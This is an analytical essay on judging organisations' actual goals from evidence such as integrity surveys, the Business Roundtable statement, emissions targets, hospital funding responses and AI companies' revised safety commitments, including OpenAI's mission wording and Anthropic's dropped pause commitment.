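Advertised integrity would be weak evidence of honesty even if honest companies advertised it slightly more often than dishonest ones. Suppose 75% of honest companies and 65% of dishonest ones advertise integrity on their websites. Someone who was 70% confident that a company was honest would become only 73% confident after seeing that its website did this.

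Employees' opinions were more informative. In a larger sample of 679 companies, Guiso and colleagues measured integrity by employees' answers to the statement "Management's actions match its words". Among companies listed on a stock exchange, those with higher scores tended to have a higher market value relative to their assets. Listed companies scored about 0.12 points lower than similar private ones on a five-point scale, a fairly large gap given that the standard deviation across companies was 0.25.

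The main difficulty is the halo effect, in which employees who are happy at work tend to agree with every favourable statement about their employer. The researchers tried to remove this effect by controlling for answers to less relevant statements, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", but some results depended on which statement they chose. Companies with higher integrity scores attracted more job applicants with one control and fewer with another.

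The difference between listed and private companies doesn't show that a stock market listing damages integrity, because companies that choose to list may have differed beforehand. Only two companies in the sample took the survey both before and after listing. The integrity score fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of American companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation signed by 181 of them. The association had maintained since 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The signatories promised to deliver value to all stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and local communities. Because this official goal changed on a known date, researchers could check whether conduct changed too.

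Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies in 2018 and 2020. They weighted the other companies so that, as a group, they matched the signatories on size, profitability, debt, growth and several other characteristics. They measured conduct mainly with a database of penalties above $5,000 for breaking federal laws.

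Signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than their peers to receive a penalty in a given year. About 54% of the weighted sample received one, which implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for their peers. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 points for environmental ones. Signatories also spent about 4.4 times as much on lobbying and emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no sign that these gaps narrowed after the companies signed.

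The study's main weakness is its timing. The pandemic disrupted business in 2020, and a company that began to treat its workers better in late 2019 might not have a cleaner record a year later. Raghunandan and Rajgopal repeated the analysis with two years on each side of the signing and got similar results, but they acknowledge that improvements could still come later. Prominent companies may also have worse penalty records partly because inspectors examine them more closely.

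In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita studied whether the companies treated the statement as a commitment. They collected more than 600 documents from 128 signatories, covering the two years after the statement. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines in this period kept an explicit commitment to put shareholders first. Most signatories did not mention the statement in the documents they sent to shareholders before annual meetings. All the signatories continued to tie directors' pay to the share price, and none tied it to the treatment of employees or customers.

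Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals about how the company would put the statement into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing the statement did not require them to change anything.

These documents are better evidence about legal obligations than about conduct. To avoid lawsuits, a company's lawyers may deny that a statement requires any change, and managers can raise wages without amending the bylaws. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the signatories as a group had worse records than their peers before signing, which makes it hard to accept any defence that they already treated their stakeholders well and had no need to change.

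Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had higher ratings for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment. The ratings are weak evidence because research cited by Raghunandan and Rajgopal shows that such scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses about itself. The departures from Russia are more persuasive because leaving a market costs money, although companies with well-known brands also faced strong public pressure to leave.

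Companies' words may be more informative when they are less rehearsed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal discuss work by Chava, Du and Malakar (2021), who found that companies that talked about environmental topics on calls with investors later reduced their toxic releases. Managers often have to answer analysts' questions on these calls, so it is harder for them to stick to flattering subjects.

The Roundtable statement suggests that an official goal can change while the operative goal stays the same. It also suggests that observers should not assume a company will behave worse after withdrawing such a statement, because if signing it did not change the company's conduct, withdrawing it may not either.

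### How often companies meet their published targets

A numerical target with a deadline is easier to check than a statement of purpose. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) looked for reported outcomes from 1,041 companies that had set targets for reducing their carbon emissions by 2020. Of these companies, 633 reported success, 88 reported failure, and 320 (31%) reported no outcome.

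A company can stop mentioning a target once its deadline arrives. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reported that in 2017 the airline Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention this target. Finnair had set two new ones, to halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

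The overall success rate depends on what happened at the 320 silent companies:

| Assumption about the 320 silent companies | Share of all companies that met their target | Share that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| All of them met it | 92% | 8% |
| They did as well as the companies that reported | 88% | 12% |
| Half of them met it | 76% | 24% |
| None of them met it | 61% | 39% |

Companies have more reason to publicise success than failure, so the true rate at which they meet their targets is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top. An observer who counted only reported outcomes would conclude that they meet nearly nine in ten.

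Even the reported successes may overstate how much companies changed. Companies choose their own targets, and some choose easy ones. They can also lower their reported emissions by buying certificates for renewable electricity. *Emission Impossible* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, one based on the local power grid and the other on the company's contracts and certificates. Emissions have recently fallen faster by the second measure, which suggests that much of the reported progress came from these contracts and certificates rather than from cleaner electricity where the companies operate.

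Lu (2025) found that the media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and found no significant reaction in the stock market. Since nobody punished most of these companies for failing, their targets were closer to cheap talk than to costly signals.

These figures can help an observer set sensible expectations, but they don't show how suspicious to be. The vaccine foundation's observer was initially 70% confident that the foundation had a public-benefit goal, and gave a dropped pledge a probability of 0.1 under that goal and 0.4 under a revenue goal. Together these numbers imply a 19% chance that the pledge will be dropped. If the observer decides that 31% is more realistic, at least one of the two probabilities has to rise.

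The pledge's disappearance should lower the observer's confidence in the public-benefit goal, but by how much depends on which probability rises. If the probabilities of disappearance under both goals rise in proportion, the likelihood ratio stays at 0.25 and confidence falls to 37%. If only the probability under the public-benefit goal rises, to 0.27, confidence falls to 61%. To tell which case applies, the observer would need separate figures for organisations with each goal, which Jiang and colleagues could not provide.

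Emissions targets may also be a poor guide to other promises. They usually commit a company to gradual improvements by a fixed date. A pledge to stop a profitable activity under certain conditions, like Anthropic's former commitment to pause, could be much harder to keep.

### Whether leaders determine what companies do

When a company replaces its chief executive, observers often expect the new leader's past to predict the company's future. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested this by following about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. Their method can be summarised as:

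policy = company effect + year effect + manager effect + other known influences + error

The policy might be how much a company invests or how many other companies it buys. The company effect covers whatever is always unusual about that company, and the year effect covers conditions that affect every company at once. If a manager moves from a retailer to a carmaker, and both make unusually many acquisitions while that manager is there, the model attributes some of the extra acquisitions to the manager. It could not do this for someone who had worked at only one company, because what looks like the manager's influence might be a feature of the company.

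Bertrand and Schoar found that managers mattered for a wide range of decisions about investment, finance and organisation. Adding manager effects to their model raised the share of variation it explained in the number of acquisitions from about 25% to 36%. They also found patterns that looked like personal styles. For example, managers with MBA degrees tended to follow more aggressive strategies.

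A decade later, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, cast doubt on this interpretation. They used a large database of listed American companies and separated chief executive departures that the company had chosen from those it had not, such as deaths. If leaders impose their own styles, companies should change course unusually sharply, in various directions, after departures they had not chosen. Fee and colleagues found no unusually large changes after these departures, but they did find them after departures that the company had chosen.

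The two studies disagree mainly because of who decided that a change was needed. Suppose the boards of two companies want to cut research spending, and each in turn hires the same manager, who is known for cutting costs. Spending falls at both companies, so Bertrand and Schoar's method attributes the cuts to the manager. But the boards had already decided on the cuts, and could have hired someone similar if this manager had been unavailable.

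When a leader leaves unexpectedly, no one has decided beforehand to change course, so the board may be satisfied with the existing strategy and look for a successor who will continue it. The company's policies would then barely change, even if a different successor could have changed them a great deal. Fee and colleagues' result therefore suggests that boards usually choose leaders who will do roughly what the board wants, and doesn't show that leaders have no influence.

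Fee and colleagues also found that the changes after planned departures were larger when the company could probably choose from more candidates. They took this as a sign that leaders do have effects, and that boards anticipate those effects when choosing whom to hire.

Fee and colleagues argue that the standard statistical test for manager effects is unsuitable. One reason to be wary of it is that company policies often drift slowly. A company may borrow heavily for five years and cautiously for the next five, for reasons unrelated to its leaders. Anyone in charge for one of those periods would appear to have a distinctive style. Bertrand and Schoar's interpretation also requires that managers carry their styles from one employer to the next, and Fee and colleagues found no evidence that they do.

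In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) also followed managers who moved between companies, and found that managers help explain how exposed a company is to movements in the whole market. But this method does not by itself show whether managers caused the differences in exposure or companies hired them to produce those differences.

The most useful question an observer can ask about a new leader is often who appointed them and why. If a board dismisses a cautious chief executive and hires an aggressive one, the appointment is evidence about the board's goals, and the change probably began before the new leader arrived. If the chief executive dies and the board promotes a deputy, there is less reason to expect a change of plan.

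These studies mostly cover large listed companies whose boards can choose and dismiss the chief executive, so they probably understate the influence of a founder who controls the votes. They also measure financial decisions such as debt and investment, which offer little direct evidence on whether a leader would keep a moral commitment.

### What hospitals did with new money

A change in funding can reveal an organisation's goals if the organisation did not control the reasons for the change. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) studied one such change in California. In 1990, the state changed its version of Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Hospitals that treated a large share of poor patients began to receive generous extra payments. The change affected nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals at the same time,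 so Duggan could compare how they responded.

The first step is to work out what each goal predicts. Suppose each patient in a group costs a hospital $1,000 to treat and Medicaid pays $900. A hospital that cares only about money will avoid these patients, because it loses $100 on each one. A hospital that values treating a poor patient at $200 will accept them, because that value exceeds the loss. If the payment then rises to $1,100, the first hospital will start accepting these patients, while the second will already have been treating them.

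The second step is to find organisations whose goals are already fairly clear. For-profit hospitals can serve as a benchmark because their owners expect a return. If nonprofit hospitals have more charitable goals, they should respond differently to the same payments.

Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded to the new incentives as strongly as for-profit ones. Both attracted more Medicaid patients, who had become profitable, and left most of the uninsured poor to public hospitals.

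This result alone would not prove that the nonprofits had little interest in charity. A charitable hospital short of money might have wanted to treat more Medicaid patients all along but been unable to afford the losses. It might also pursue profitable patients to subsidise unprofitable ones. Of the four explanations, a lifted constraint could account for the change in the hospital's behaviour.

The third step is to see what the hospitals did with the money. If a lack of funds had been preventing nonprofit hospitals from helping the poor, the extra revenue should have gone into care. Duggan found that they mostly used it to build up their financial assets, as for-profit hospitals did.

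| What changed | What a hospital focused on the poor would do | What a hospital focused on its finances would do | What the nonprofit hospitals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients became profitable | Treat more of them if losses had prevented this before | Compete for them | Competed for them as strongly as for-profit hospitals |
| Uninsured patients stayed unprofitable | Use some of the new money to treat more of them | Leave them to other hospitals | Left most of them to public hospitals |
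| Revenue increased | Spend it on better or cheaper care | Save it | Mostly added it to their financial assets |

The first row does little to distinguish the two goals, because it is evidence only that nonprofit hospitals respond to money, as almost any organisation does. The second and third rows are more informative.

Public hospitals did not compete for the newly profitable patients in the same way. The local governments that owned them reduced their own subsidies almost as fast as the new money arrived. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, because the owner covers a hospital's losses and takes away its gains. Public hospital managers therefore had little to gain from pursuing profitable patients, so their behaviour does not show that they cared more about the poor. Duggan concluded that this constraint was the critical difference between the types of hospital.

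He also found that the large increase in spending did not improve the health of the poor. This finding matters for judging the programme but is weaker evidence about goals, since a hospital can try to improve its patients' health and fail.

The argument is weakest on savings. A nonprofit hospital might reasonably save for a new building, or doubt that the extra payments would last. Savings could also support charitable work later, and Duggan studied only about the first five years. To rule this out, an observer would have to follow the money for longer or check whether the hospital spent it on the poor once its reserves were high.

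The results are also averages, and nonprofits varied. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2000), Duggan found that nonprofits responded much more strongly to the new payments in areas with many for-profit hospitals. Differences in their finances did not explain this. The make-up of their governing boards also varied between areas, in a pattern consistent with the idea that for-profit neighbours make a nonprofit more interested in profit. An organisation's operative goals may therefore depend partly on its competitors, even if its legal form and stated mission stay the same.

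Formal changes of purpose were rare by comparison. PPIC's *Majority of California Hospitals Now Owned by Large Multihospital Corporations* reports that over 12 years, 15 of the state's hospitals changed from nonprofit to for-profit and 14 changed the other way. About 80% of ownership changes did not alter the hospital's profit status. Conversions attracted much public attention, but an observer who tracked only them would have missed the similarity Duggan found between nonprofits and for-profits.

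### When start-ups abandon their founders' model

The studies of leaders and hospitals mostly concern established organisations, but James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley, where a founder's intentions should still be recent. *The Road Taken* (1996), an early paper from the project, covers 100 companies in their first decade. The researchers interviewed founders about how they had originally planned to manage their staff, then compared those plans with how the companies developed.

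They called these plans employment models or blueprints. A founder with a "commitment" model hired people who fitted the culture and hoped they would stay long-term. One with a "star" model recruited the most talented people and gave them a lot of independence. Under an "autocratic" model, employees worked mainly for the pay and managers supervised them closely. A blueprint includes promises about what the company will value in its staff, and people may have joined because of those promises, but it is not the same as the company's goal.

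In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) compared companies that changed their model with companies that kept it. More employees left after a change, and higher turnover in turn harmed the company's later performance. They reported that the additional departures came mainly from the longest-serving employees, and called this "old guard disenchantment".

This is consistent with Benjamin Schneider's theory that people who no longer fit an organisation tend to leave. But Baron and colleagues measured turnover, not values, so they can't show that the companies' goals shifted as people left.

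*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), a later paper from the same project, separated the effects of changing a company's employment model from those of changing its leader. It examined whether companies survived, whether they went public and how their valuations changed. The researchers expected both changes to be disruptive, but thought a new model would be worse because it is more closely tied to the company's identity. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), replacing a founding chief executive with an outsider temporarily slowed the growth of a company's share price but did not significantly raise its risk of failure, and changing the employment model did more harm.

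The main objection is that companies don't change their models at random. A start-up that is running out of money may impose stricter controls, and experienced employees may leave because they see it is in trouble. The company's problems would then have caused both the change of model and the departures. Founders may also have described their original plans differently in hindsight. Nothing in these companies' histories resembles an experiment in the way that the deaths of chief executives or the change in California's hospital funding did.

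A wave of departures after a change of plan is therefore good evidence that long-serving employees think the company has broken an understanding with them, but weaker evidence about why the leaders broke it. Employees might leave in similar numbers if the leaders had run out of money, adopted new goals, or never intended to keep their promises. The reasons departing employees give can help separate these explanations, as can whether they accuse the leaders of changing or of having misled them from the start.

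## AI companies' published commitments compared over time

Founders may remember their original plans differently after dropping them, but a dated document preserves the original wording. An observer can compare successive versions of a document and mark what was added, deleted or moved, producing what programmers call a diff. This method suits AI companies because they have published mission statements, voluntary commitments and safety frameworks, and have revised many of them within a few years.

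### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits of its kind must describe their mission each year on a tax return called Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording for 2016 to 2024 and shows the changes as a series of diffs. The question on the form is the same every year, so a change in the answer is unlikely to reflect a different audience or format. The answer also has some legal weight, since the tax authority can use it to judge whether the organisation still qualifies for its tax exemption.

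| Tax year | Mission wording | Includes "safely"? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; openly share plans | No |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and openly sharing plans | No |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" | No |
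| 2021 | Build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | No |
| 2022–2023 | Build such AI so that it "safely benefits humanity" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | No |

OpenAI first included "safely" in the mission statement on its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, kept the word in its return for 2023 and dropped it from the next one. The 2016 text republished by Siviq, OpenAI's return for 2020 and the 2021 text extracted by Intellispect all mention "safe" AI technology but don't contain "safely". Press accounts differ on when the word appeared, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that it had been in every filing before OpenAI dropped it. The full texts that Gioino reproduced contain six different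 wordings, so there were five changes, not the six in the headline.

The error makes the 2024 change look like the removal of a founding promise, when OpenAI had added the word only two returns earlier. But OpenAI made a bigger change by also removing the older phrase about safe AI technology, which left its mission description with no mention of safety for the first time.

Dating the changes in OpenAI's tax returns by tax year would place them before events that may have caused them. According to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI signed its 2018 return on 15 November 2019, months after it had created a profit-making subsidiary, and its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after it completed its restructuring.

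An observer should also check whether deleted words have moved elsewhere. In the same return for 2024, OpenAI still described its work as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and reported that it had set up a board committee on safety and security. OpenAI's charter had contained almost the same sentence as the shorter mission since 2018, so the company may simply have replaced the old wording in its tax returns with its usual public wording.

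The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who noticed the deletion, was more critical. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, he pointed out that the deletion coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profit. He also wrote, in a passage that Gioino quoted, that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if their missions did not mention it. This concern is reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, because a regulator or court can more easily enforce a written purpose.

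OpenAI's removal of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may be more informative about its goals. Gioino reported that in late 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured to let them own shares without a cap on profits. After agreeing to those terms, OpenAI could hardly keep describing itself as unconstrained. But an observer who has already taken the terms into account should not count the new wording as independent evidence. The private messages of OpenAI's leaders, some of which later came out in court, are a better guide to why they wanted the money.

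### Scoring companies against their promises

Comparing versions of a company's commitments shows which promises it has dropped, but not whether it kept them while they were in force. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers separately looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

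The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept that part of its promise. But only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others, publish nothing about them and still score zero. It might also have good reasons not to publish, since details of its security could help a thief.

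A zero is therefore stronger evidence that a company broke a promise if a company that had kept it would probably have announced it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a company has a programme to detect spies among its staff. If only a fifth of companies with such programmes mention them in public, finding no mention should lower the estimate only to 55%. Companies have more reason to publicise rewards for reporting flaws, which work only if people know about them. If 95% of companies that offer rewards advertise them, finding no advertisement should lower the same 60% estimate to 7%.

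Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The average score on this commitment was 17%. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but it does not fit the company scores they report. Fewer companies (eight) scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, but that result is more worrying.

High scores can be uninformative too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither received full marks. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but any company selling a product would want to do that anyway.

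Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early reflected a company's existing practices more than it changed them.

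SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps were not due to a lack of known methods.

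Most of the frameworks left important decisions to the company's discretion. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, for instance, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. Judging companies by counting their broken promises is therefore risky, because a company that makes precise commitments is more likely to be found breaking one than a company that promises almost nothing. Anthropic, which had the highest score, later attracted the most criticism for retreating from its commitments.

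### Learning or weakening

A company can weaken a commitment by deleting it, as Google did in 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or by changing "will" to "may", which is harder to notice. Stelling and colleagues found several such wording changes in two frameworks that companies revised while the study was under way.

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said instead that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances with a statement that it "may" do so.

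Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger threshold as AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the three councils that reviewed the company's decisions with "appropriate governance function", and added a provision that let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk competitors had already created.

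Neither company clearly justified its changes, and Stelling and colleagues do not conclude that either had become less careful. A company may learn that its original commitment was badly designed, or it may simplify a public document while making its internal rules stricter. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of each change and the reason for it, so that outsiders can tell whether a company revised a commitment because of something it learned or just weakened it.

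A stated reason is useful mainly because others can check it. If Google DeepMind had explained that nobody could measure the 2020–2024 rate of progress reliably, other researchers could have tried to measure it. But a company that had lost interest in safety could also publish a plausible reason, so a log alone would not be enough to tell what its leaders wanted.

The direction of the changes is another clue, since a company that revises its commitments as it learns should sometimes find that one was too weak. Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered a score, so their lists can't show the overall direction. Google DeepMind's revision, for example, also added a threshold for AI that could manipulate people on a large scale.

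A company will find it harder to justify loosening a rule a week before releasing a model that would have broken it than doing so a year earlier. Observers should also ask whether the new text achieves the purpose of the old one by other means.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026 with a long explanation. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards fell behind.

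Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. GovAI found that the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, was looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also invest heavily in persuading the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was unconditional.

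| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Implied commitment to pause | No commitment to pause |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from less strict safeguards and adds more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection of model weights against hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
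| AI that can automate AI research | Anthropic will make a positive case that the risk is acceptable | Anthropic will pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
| Public reporting | Mainly reports about particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

The new roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that proved more effective, if it could do so at a similar cost. It kept its existing safeguards.

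The first of the three main reasons Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too weak.

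Anthropic also gave reasons based on its circumstances, saying that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

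Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't reached a danger threshold, since declaring that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that incentive might make the company's risk reports more honest, but it is also no longer obliged to stop if it reports an unacceptable risk.

The GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund initially disliked the change but later became more positive about it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused anyway, and that it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. But they criticised the company for failing to correct people who thought the commitment was binding. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in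 narrow circumstances.

Their defence of the change is also a criticism of the original promise. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, dropping the commitment suggests that outsiders gave the company too much credit for making it, and reveals little about how its goals have changed since 2023.

Across the three versions, competition went from justifying an exception in an emergency, to justifying an ordinary exception, to being a reason not to make the commitment at all. Leaders could have made these changes because they were learning how strong the competition was, or because they cared less about safety each year.

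Anthropic's conduct under the old policy counts somewhat in its favour. In May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons although it was unsure whether its models had reached the threshold. A company that regarded the policy as publicity could have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait. However, Anthropic says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so they don't show what it would have done if the cost had been high.

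Anthropic's openness about the change is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems, because the company also had a legal reason to be candid. A California law lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework, so leaving in a promise that Anthropic expected to break could have become a legal risk. This was probably not the main motive, since Anthropic has a separate document for meeting its legal obligations and the fine would be small for a company of its size.

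### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

Some of the distrust of Anthropic predates the February revision. In March 2024, the company released Claude 3 and announced that its strongest version outperformed competing models on most common tests. People on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, objected that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Some said they had understood this from private conversations with its leaders.

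Anthropic's published texts are more cautious. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it publicly until the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed. The text contains no promise to stay behind the frontier, though a reader could easily infer such a policy.

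In a fundraising document from about the same time, however, Anthropic told investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI then available, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). It expected the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for others to catch up. This is strong evidence that by spring 2023 Anthropic did not intend to stay behind for long.

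Part of the disagreement may come from the word "advance". A company can train a more capable model without releasing it, release one without publishing how it works, or match the best existing model without exceeding it. Someone who heard Anthropic's leaders say they would avoid one of these steps could sincerely remember a promise to avoid them all.

The leaders may also have told different groups what each wanted to hear. Cyert and March's theory of the firm as a coalition predicts this, since safety researchers and investors wanted different assurances and Anthropic needed both groups. Comparing published texts can't settle what people said in private. Emails or notes from 2021 and 2022 would be much better evidence than recollections from 2024, because people would have written them before they had a reason to feel betrayed or defend the company.

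### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment predict different conduct after February 2026.

| Explanation of the dropped pause commitment | What Anthropic would probably do next |
|---|---|
| *New beliefs*: its leaders concluded that thresholds are ambiguous and that pausing alone achieves little | Look for better tests, and restore firm thresholds if it finds them; support pauses that include competitors |
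| *New constraints*: competition and politics made the commitment too expensive | Support binding rules for everyone, including rules that cost it money; accept more restraint if it gains a clear lead |
| *New goals*: growth now matters more to its leaders than safety | Loosen its remaining commitments when they become expensive; support only rules that harm competitors more |
| *A goal that always differed*: the commitment was a way to attract staff and goodwill | Behave as under new goals, but with private records from 2023 showing that its leaders never expected to pause |

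Anthropic's conduct after 2026 is most useful for distinguishing the first two explanations from the last two. It can't easily separate the last two from each other. The first two are also hard to tell apart, because a company that thinks pausing alone is useless and one that can't afford to pause alone would both want competitors to be bound as well.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

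This is what the first two explanations predict. It also partly answers GovAI's criticism from earlier in the year that a company blaming a lack of collective action should have pushed harder for regulation.

One objection is that these calls don't commit Anthropic to anything. It can ask for a law and carry on as before until the law passes, which may never happen. If its leaders expect Congress to refuse, they risk almost nothing by asking. Calling for rules may even be profitable. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competition.

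The objection is strongest against the September call, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed, because a statement shared by companies with different records does little to distinguish them. The November plan is more specific, and some of it would burden Anthropic. A waiting period would most affect companies that rely on their own models for research, and evaluators on Anthropic's premises could publicise its failures. Neither rule would much affect new companies without frontier models, which counts against Sacks's reading. However, a large company could more easily afford outside testing.

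Suppose an observer is 60% confident that one of the first two explanations is right, and thinks Anthropic would publish a plan with these calls with probability 0.8 if so and 0.5 if not. Seeing the plan should raise the observer's confidence to about 71%. If the observer thinks a company focused on growth would be just as likely to publish it, their confidence should stay at 60%.

Anthropic's pause on general releases in late November is better evidence, because it was costly and no law required it. But the waiting period in Amodei's plan applies to using a model for AI research, and a company can withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it. The pause therefore doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the restraint it has proposed for others.

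Anthropic could answer the objection without falling behind by publishing a pledge to observe the waiting period as soon as certain named competitors agreed to do the same. A company that only wanted to appear cautious would find this risky, because the competitors might agree and it would then be bound. Anthropic's existing promise to match competitors' safeguards is a weak version of such a pledge, since Anthropic decides for itself whether the costs are similar.

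### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

A proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made on 30 November 2026 bears more directly on what a company would do with great power. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than give up human control.

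OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If companies agreed on a threshold score, outsiders could see when one of them had passed it. This proposal is more precise than OpenAI's 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence, which Scott Alexander had criticised for leaving the company to decide when caution should begin.

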